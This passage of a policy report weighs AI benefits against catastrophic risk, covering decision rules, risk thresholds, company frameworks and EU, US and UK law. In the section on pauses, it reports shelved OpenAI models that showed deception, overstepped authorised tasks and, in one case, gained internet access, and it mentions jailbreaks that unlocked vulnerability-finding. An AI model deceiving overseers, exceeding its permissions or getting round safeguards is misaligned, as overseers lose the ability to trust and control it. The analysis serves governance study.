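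The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. If a natural pandemic arrived while vaccine researchers were waiting for the model, people could die because of the delay. A company that had to prove its model safe before releasing it would, by the same logic, have to prove that delaying the release was safe. The strong version gives an answer only if people ignore the harms of inaction. The Rio version largely avoids this problem because it asks for cost-effective measures, but someone then has to estimate their costs and effects.

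**Avoiding the worst case.** Under this rule, which economists call maximin, the company compares only the worst result of each option (−1,000, −100 and 0) and therefore withholds the model. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, defends maximin for cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in disaster. Extinction risk fits the first and third conditions fairly well but the second less well, since a patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about what AI might add.

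The standard objection to maximin is that it ignores probability, so a one-in-a-trillion disaster counts as much as a likely one. The result also depends on which disasters the company considers. Suppose a natural pandemic would cost $2 trillion without the model, or $500 billion if vaccine researchers had it. The worst result of withholding the model is now a loss of $2 trillion, compared with $1 trillion for a general release and $500 billion for release to vetted users. Maximin previously ruled out any release, but now favours starting with vetted users.

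**Permitting innovation until someone shows harm.** The company releases the model to everyone, and courts and regulators deal with any harm later. Adam Thierer, a US policy analyst, calls this "permissionless innovation". The best argument for it is that nobody can predict the most valuable uses of a new technology. Regulators also tend to be too cautious, because they get blamed for accidents but rarely for inventions that never appeared. The early internet grew quickly in the United States under a similar approach.

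This approach works well when people can notice a harm, stop it and compensate the victims. It fails in the "dangerous" column of the table, because few companies could pay for $1 trillion of damage and nobody could reverse the deaths. Its defenders usually make an exception for serious harm that someone can demonstrate in advance, which brings back the evidence dilemma.

Much of this disagreement disappears when there is a middle option, such as releasing the model to vetted users first. That option has the highest expected value if the probability of danger is between 1.1% and 23%. It also satisfies the Rio version of the precautionary principle, and it is the maximin choice once the company counts the pandemic. Anthropic chose something similar for Mythos. The choice of rule matters more when the only options are to release a model irreversibly or not at all.

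### Risk thresholds in aviation and nuclear power

A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or a halt. The one-in-a-billion limit for US airliners is an example. A manufacturer can't get approval for a plane a thousand times more dangerous by showing that it would save airlines $50 billion. Engineers and regulators therefore don't have to weigh cheap flights against lives for each new plane.

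Benefits still matter when someone sets the acceptable level of risk. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), the engineer Chauncey Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power equal to the risks people routinely accept in daily life, about one death a year per 10,000 people. His design target was at least a thousand times stricter. Society accepts some risk in return for electricity, but it decides how much once, before a particular plant's profits are at stake.

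In 1986, US nuclear regulators adopted the goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. They also use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With about 95 reactors in the United States, even that strict threshold would allow roughly one such accident a century.

A limit on each person's risk isn't enough for catastrophes. Starr's upper limit alone would allow a disaster that killed a million people, or one person in 8,000 worldwide, to happen in four years out of five. Regulators therefore also limit the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. Official British guidance treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

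By these standards, the figures in the AI debate are very high. A 1% chance of extinction over ten years, the baseline in Jones's spending model, is ten times Starr's upper limit. The AI Futures Project's suggested limit of 1% a month comes to about 11% a year, which would be more than a thousand times Starr's limit if everyone died when humans lost control.

Showing that an AI model meets such a threshold is much harder than showing that a plane does. If an aircraft has three independent control systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Three copies of one AI model aren't independent, because an input that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. Developers could quickly collect a billion hours of use by running millions of copies, but ordinary use shows little about the rare situations in which a model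 could do great damage.

Bengio and colleagues found that AI companies typically don't set numerical risk limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that the company require structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls that goal an aspiration and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

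### The argument that AI thresholds are too loose

Khlaaf and Myers West, researchers at the AI Now Institute, argue that companies and AI safety organisations are setting thresholds too loosely, and that the decision isn't theirs to make. In Starr's view, technical experts in a democracy measure a risk, and the public's representatives decide whether to accept it. No public body has agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, so developers have decided for themselves.

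Their main concern is the use of AI in weapons and critical infrastructure. They accuse developers of using a supposed arms race with China, and speculation about extinction, to justify systems that established safety standards would not allow. They object that the industry has borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (testing a system by attacking it) but dropped the strict requirements behind them. They point out that Starr worked during a real nuclear arms race and did not use it as a reason to weaken safety limits.

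The argument about who should decide is strong, especially because the people at risk include many who will never use the technology. The claim about extinction is weaker. Some people cite the danger as a reason to build AI before a rival does, but many of those who worry most about it want much stricter limits, as proposals to slow AI development show.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their argument is only partly convincing. If an AI system missed half as many tumours as doctors, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. But if a thousand hospitals used the same system, one flaw could affect all of them at once, while doctors rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. Comparing AI with people helps to estimate average harm, but not the chance of a very large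 failure.

### What company frameworks allow

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for managing severe risks as its models improve. Most frameworks contain if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must add certain safeguards before release. The details of these commitments often leave room for other considerations, even though each looks like a threshold that benefits can't override.

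| Developer and version | At the highest threshold | What else can count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | An unconditional plan for itself and stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Benefits, marginal risk and rivals' conduct |
| OpenAI, 2025 (under revision) | Halt development until safeguards are strong enough | Rivals' releases |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Apply mitigations matched to the capability | Whether others adopt similar measures |
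| Meta, 2025 | Stop development | Marginal risk |

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had earlier promised to pause development if it lacked the required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standards on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

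Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The company may also consider how much risk its models add beyond that from other developers' AI systems. If the industry's models pose a high overall risk and this comparison is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

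Rivals' conduct can also make Anthropic stricter. If it has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic has replaced firm commitments with its own judgment that benefits exceed risks, though he appreciates its honesty about this. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalls Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Anthropic's collective-action argument is reasonable, but it could justify almost any release as long as competitors keep going. A company is also a poor judge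 of how much the world benefits from its success. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists a section on that benefit in the August 2026 report.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". The 2025 version let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

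In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching that level led to stronger safeguards for release rather than a ban. OpenAI had already begun to rewrite the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

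Google DeepMind wrote in early 2025 that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar measures. Meta's framework includes marginal risk in its definition of the threshold. A model is "critical" only if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic scenario, so a capability that people can already get elsewhere doesn't count.

These exceptions are more dangerous together than separately. Suppose five developers have similar models. Each can correctly argue that withholding its own would change little, because the other four are available. All five then release their models, although the world would be safer if none did. A threshold that changes with rivals' behaviour can't prevent this, so a regulator has good reason to set one threshold for everyone.

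### Pauses, a shelved model and an outside review

A developer can sometimes pause work despite competition, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Caution also requires extra computing power, which OpenAI needs to monitor its models, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes.

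The company stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited roughly a month longer for an upgrade and could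 use the existing models in the meantime.

OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, whereas most framework thresholds are based on what a model could do. But OpenAI also chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result. Short pauses also don't show what a company would do if safety required it to fall a year behind.

Outside reviews are a partial remedy. In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The claim could still be true, but a decision to release a dangerous technology should not depend on that chance.

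In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

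A safety argument based on an AI's limited capability doesn't last long. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it nearly triples in six months, the longest gap between Anthropic's reports. The company could truthfully call the risk low in one report and need far better safeguards by the next.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models also help people other than the local developers who adapt them to their own languages. Bengio and colleagues point out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most researchers and small companies can only build on someone else's. With the weights (the model's trained parameters), a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. The United Nations panel adds that the original developer can't later cut off access.

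The same features make misuse harder to stop. Users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model, and the developer can't see what they do with it. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Websites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined criminal can keep a copy or get one from someone else. Open release therefore removes the middle option that made agreement easier in the comparison of four decision rules.

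People on both sides often accept marginal risk as the right test. If a new open model can do nothing dangerous that existing tools can't, blocking it gives up benefits and prevents no harm. They disagree about which existing tools to compare it with. Suppose the chance of a successful biological attack is 1% a year without AI, 1.5% with the open models already available, and 1.6% if a company releases a new one. The new model adds only 0.1 percentage points to today's risk, but the total would then be 0.6 points higher than without AI.

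If a regulator allowed any release that added less than 0.2 points to the current level, ten models that each added 0.1 points could all pass and together raise the yearly chance from 1.5% to 2.5%. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. A fixed baseline prevents it but can penalize the latest developer for risk that earlier ones created. If the regulator allowed a total of 0.5 points above the level without AI, it would have to block the new model, although blocking it would lower the risk by only 0.1 points.

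The current level of risk is the better baseline for judging what one release would change, while a fixed level is better for judging a policy that will govern many releases. A regulator could use both by limiting the total risk that new models add each year, much as some governments cap total pollution. It would still have to estimate how much risk each model adds, which nobody can yet do reliably.

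A developer might also compare its model with models that others will soon release. At the end of 2025, the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent model in six months, releasing one now brings the danger forward by six months. But the rival may be justifying its own release the same way, in which case neither release was inevitable.

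The same baseline has to apply to both risks and benefits. If an almost identical open model already exists, a new one adds little danger, but also little benefit for the hospital and the local developer. Counting all the benefits of open models but only the marginal risk of the newest one makes its release look better than it is, and doing the reverse makes it look worse.

Developers can reduce the danger before release. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as adding defences afterwards, though it may also remove useful knowledge. A company can also retrain its own model to be harmful and test the result, as OpenAI did before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. OpenAI reported that the retrained versions did not reach its High capability threshold.

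Another precaution is to offer the model online for a few months before publishing the weights. If the wait costs users $1 billion and a dangerous release would cause $50 billion of harm, waiting is worthwhile as long as it has more than a 2% chance of revealing the danger in time. It can't reveal every danger, because better software tools and training methods can make a model more capable, and possibly unsafe, years after its release.

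## How laws and governments strike the balance

A law can hold every developer in its territory to the same threshold, whereas a company can loosen its own when a rival releases a similar model. Few AI laws compare total benefits with total risks. Most list the harms that trigger duties. They allow for benefits indirectly, by exempting research and small firms, postponing deadlines or requiring disclosure instead of permission. Unusually, the main frontier bill before the US Congress makes the comparison of benefits with risks the legal test.

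### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both uses and models. A company that sells AI for a high-risk use, such as hiring or credit scoring, must manage the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. The Act also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

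The Act doesn't define how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for models, leaves most of that decision to developers. It names four risks they must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines levels, mainly by what a model can do, and decides which are acceptable. It then tests the model and allows a margin for error. If the developer judges the risk acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

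Suppose a developer decides not to sell any model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Its tests show that a new model can help with seven of the ten difficult steps. The developer must judge whether seven is too close to the limit, given that the tests may have missed something and that users may later connect the model to better tools. The Commission's AI Office can then ask the developer to justify its judgment.

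The Code bases this decision on risk, so a developer doesn't have to show that the benefits are larger. But a developer that writes its own criteria can make them loose to protect its sales. Voluntary company frameworks have the same weakness. The EU system is stronger because an outside body can examine the criteria and the Commission can impose fines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

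The EU's AI Act accounts for benefits mostly through exemptions. It doesn't cover AI built only for scientific research, and it reduces the paperwork for open-source models without systemic risk. Lawmakers had little evidence to support the duties they placed on the most capable models. They added these duties after the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which predated ChatGPT, and used training computation as a proxy for how dangerous a model is.

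The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't cover the duties for the most capable models.

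The argument for the delay is partly about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind in advanced technology, partly because of its rules. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk stage until governments understood its drawbacks better. According to Joshua Levine's 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian US think tank, the seven largest US technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and US start-ups attracted 165% more venture capital in 2023.

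These figures are weak evidence against the AI Act, which became law only in 2024 and so can't have caused a gap that already existed in 2023. Older rules, such as the EU's 2018 privacy law, may have contributed, but in his report Draghi also blames fragmented markets, scarce investment and expensive energy.

A better argument for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready, so firms would have had to guess how to comply. Suppose the high-risk duties prevent €600 million of harm a year, and compliance costs €400 million a year with finished standards and €1 billion without them. Starting before the standards are ready would then lose a net €400 million a year, while starting afterwards would gain a net €200 million.

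Over 100 civil society groups opposed the Omnibus package as a retreat from people's rights. During the delay, applicants rejected by a faulty hiring system have less protection, and firms that prepared on time have paid for work their slower competitors could put off. A delay also makes the next deadline less believable. The Commission originally proposed linking the start date to the arrival of the standards, with a final deadline. That would have fitted the argument better than fixed dates, because in the example each extra year of delay after the standards are ready loses €200 million.

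The Omnibus also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The harm is easy to see and such apps have almost no legitimate use, so lawmakers could act quickly without giving up much.

### The United States moves from promotion to access limits

Three days into his second term, President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as the Cato Institute quotes the order. Under the plan, released in July 2025, agencies were to remove rules that hold AI back, speed up permits for data centres and consider giving less AI funding to states with burdensome laws. To limit risks, the plan called for testing frontier models for dangers to national security and screening orders of synthetic DNA. The administration justified the plan mainly by citing a race with rival countries, not by estimating how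 much existing rules were slowing growth.

An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) describes in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

The government went much further on 12 June, three days after the public release of Fable 5. In a letter, it told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from non-citizens, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government cited national security. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the trigger was Amazon's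 discovery of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that let Fable search for software flaws.

Anthropic replied with a marginal-risk argument, saying that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no more help than other public models did. If so, the order removed a useful product without making anyone safer. The government could answer that Fable was more capable than its rivals, so a wider jailbreak might follow. Outsiders had little evidence to judge which argument was stronger. The order also harmed safety, because organisations that used Mythos to find and repair flaws lost access to it too.

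The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic built a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The outcome was again the middle option of release with extra safeguards, but only after a 19-day shutdown.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a gentler version of the same process. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners on 26 June before releasing it to the public on 9 July. Before the public release, the UK's AISI found universal jailbreaks for the model's cyber abilities "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, and OpenAI said it had dealt with them. Testing before release therefore found a real weakness, but most users had to wait about two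 weeks longer for the model.

Both companies asked for a predictable process. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train models to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the list of covered models or to how officials weigh delay against danger.

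The administration still prefers agreements to laws. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when he presented the order and the accord in September. Governments and companies can change such agreements quickly, which suits a fast-moving technology, but a company that depends on officials' goodwill has less protection against arbitrary decisions.

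### California's law and the dispute over state rules

Most binding US rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's frontier law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The trigger is "catastrophic risk", which the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Delphi study set a far higher bar for a catastrophe.

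California lawmakers allowed for AI's benefits by requiring developers to disclose information rather than get permission, and by placing most duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The law doesn't require anyone to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked experts for advice. Their report recommended transparency and outside evaluation. Complying with the law costs little, but the law depends on companies reporting honestly and on time. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has argued that SpaceXAI may have broken it by releasing Grok 4.5 without the required reports. In July, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of AI developers.

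Many in Washington want a federal law that would override these state laws. Their best argument is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so 50 sets of rules would raise costs and let the strictest large state set the standard for everyone. Opponents reply that Congress might remove the only binding rules and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

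### A bill that weighs benefits against risk

The main bill in Congress on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of that draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Obernolte's office says it would help rules keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

The bill uses California's 50-person and $1 billion figures, but counts only single incidents in which a model helps with a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. It leaves out information that people can already find elsewhere, which builds marginal risk into the definition. Its duties rise with a developer's size:

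| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access |

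Few legal texts weigh AI's risks against its benefits as directly as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the Act, a verifier must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

The definition is the wrong test, though, because it depends on whether the model is worth having rather than whether a further safeguard is worth buying. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion to society and carries an expected catastrophic loss of $20 billion. The mitigation is acceptable under the definition because the benefits are larger than the expected loss. Another safeguard, costing $1 billion, would halve the expected loss and leave society $9 billion better off, but the definition doesn't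 require it. The definition also permits more danger as models become more useful. If the same model's benefits were $500 billion, it could carry an expected loss of $400 billion and still pass.

A verifier would also have to estimate the benefits. Economists' growth forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 20, so a verifier who chose a high one could approve almost anything. The bill does let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could include safeguards that the definition doesn't require. A better definition would be based on whether any available safeguard would prevent more expected harm than it costs.

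Another flaw is that the Under Secretary could raise the coverage limits on computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend it without weighing its benefits. Disobeying the order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The short time limits would reduce the benefits lost if a model were wrongly suspended.

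The bill's prospects are uncertain. After the Hugging Face incident, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By September, the bill had not moved beyond referral to two House committees (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). None of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by then (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

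### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill covers similar dangers to the FRONTIER Act but would make it harder to block a model. The table draws on *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

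| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers | Verifiers with a government licence | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Where benefits count | When a verifier judges the safeguards | When the court decides whether to block |
| Standards for evaluators | The Commerce Department sets them | The Commerce Department can't set any |
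| State frontier laws | Overridden | Overridden, and state courts can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Under the draft, the court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court wouldn't have to consider how leaving the model available could harm the public. A judge would be unlikely to ignore that danger, since it would be the subject of the case, but the draft lists only the harms that the developer can cite against an order. The court would also owe no deference to the department's experts.

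A more serious weakness is that evaluators certify themselves. A developer could choose and pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A licence that the government can revoke, as in the FRONTIER Act, gives evaluators a reason to be strict.

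The shutdown in June is the best argument for the court hearing in the draft. A single letter from the Commerce Department had removed Anthropic's main products worldwide, and a hearing would protect any developer from a mistaken or political order. But a hearing takes time, and a model that has escaped control may do its damage before a judge has read the petition. Courts could reduce this problem by reviewing an order after it takes effect, as under the FRONTIER Act.

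Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security, failed containment and automated AI research. Anthropic called the draft's language on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, also said that the text left out some of what the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a weak bill makes it the starting point for negotiations. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic had publicly asked for much more.

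### Aviation-style testing and the cost of state rules

Amodei made that public request in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks Mythos removed that uncertainty for cyberattacks, and that biological risks and loss of control may follow.

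He therefore proposes treating frontier models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test models above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model that failed. Limits on this power would guard against political favouritism.

Amodei wants faster approval for the products of AI-driven science. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to win US or European approval, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. He suggests that regulators prepare now to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests and trial participants, once the predictions prove reliable. This would shorten one of the slow steps between a discovery and its use. The slowness of drug approval also weakens the claim that safety rules for AI models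 are the main threat to medical progress.

Levine's paper for the Cato Institute makes a strong general case for restraint. Levine argues that a rule's opportunity cost includes the products that nobody builds because of it, and that a patient can't complain about a treatment no company developed. Levine adds that complicated audits favour large firms, and that small states may end up with rules written for California. State lawmakers introduced over 600 AI bills in 2024, although governors signed fewer than 100. Levine recommends that states first check which existing laws apply, then use pilot programmes and sandboxes like Utah's, which let firms experiment with some protection from liability.

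Levine doesn't estimate the opportunity cost of any particular law. He cites forecasts that AI could raise world GDP by 2–10%, but those forecasts estimate the value of AI, not the loss from a rule. His argument works best against broad laws such as Colorado's, which reaches many ordinary businesses that use AI, and is much weaker against a testing rule for a handful of developers that spend billions.

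The two proposals conflict mainly over approval before release, which Levine expects to slow industries down. By the earlier estimate, a three-month delay to a new generation of models costs US users about $4.6 billion, so a 30-day test costs them about $1.5 billion. The test breaks even if it lowers the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by 1.5 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from testing a routine upgrade, but it is plausible for a model like Mythos. This supports Amodei's idea of testing only the most capable models. Testing while the developer is still preparing the launch would cost less.

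### What Congress passed and what the public wants

While the safety bills were still pending, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for power and infrastructure projects. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls the law a major boost to the AI boom. The Senate passed it 62 to 33, and Trump had signed it by early December.

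The law also deals with an externality, since other customers on the grid may end up paying for the new power lines a data centre needs. Large data centres must now pay for their electricity and the upgrades they need. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, cites an estimate from a sponsor's office that they could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old policy. This is the textbook remedy for an externality, and it works here because engineers can measure the cost of a power line. Nobody can bill a developer in the same way for its share of pandemic risk, because nobody can measure that share.

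In December the Senate passed an amendment that may narrow the remedy by exempting data centres that mainly provide communications services. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an analysis by the environmental law group Earthjustice, which warned that the exemption could cover cloud companies and even chatbots, though it called the effect uncertain. The House had yet to vote. New York has instead become stricter, with a one-year halt on building large data centres.

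AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% think development is too slow. A separate Pew Research Center survey found that 63% think AI is advancing too quickly. These answers don't measure how dangerous AI is or how much people would give up for a slower pace. But if the public should decide what risk is acceptable, a policy of maximum speed needs a better defence than the claim that voters want the benefits.

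The midterm elections in November may increase demand for oversight. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to companies, describes large Democratic gains and predicts more congressional investigations of AI in the coming year.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators, so duties arise mostly from risks already covered by laws on medicine, finance, privacy and online safety. AISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government had introduced no bill to create them by the end of 2025.

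The UK government's evidence on benefits is mostly about adopting AI. When it launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, worth an average of up to £47 billion a year over a decade. That estimate is optimistic and exceeds every forecast in the earlier table. Whatever the true figure, most of the gain would come from hospitals, offices and factories that use AI, and most frontier developers are American.

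This supports an argument for regulating developers. If Britain gains mainly by using AI, rules for the companies that build it should reduce growth only slightly. For example, if a testing law cost developers £50 million a year and they passed all of it on to British customers, the added cost would equal about 0.1% of the £47 billion.

The argument fails if the law keeps new models out of the country. If a new generation would raise the £47 billion by 10%, a three-month delay in its British release would cost about £1.2 billion, over 20 times as much as the testing. Developers might accept a delay because Britain is a fairly small market, and Levine reports that the AI Act was already discouraging some from launching products in the EU. A British law could therefore cost much less if it accepted tests that developers already do for other governments instead of requiring separate approval.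 AISI's work on GPT-5.6 shows that British testers can find serious flaws before a model's worldwide release without making Britain wait longer than other countries.

How useful such a law would be also depends on how fast AI improves. The government's *AI Scenarios 2030* considers futures in which progress slows, continues or accelerates.

### China

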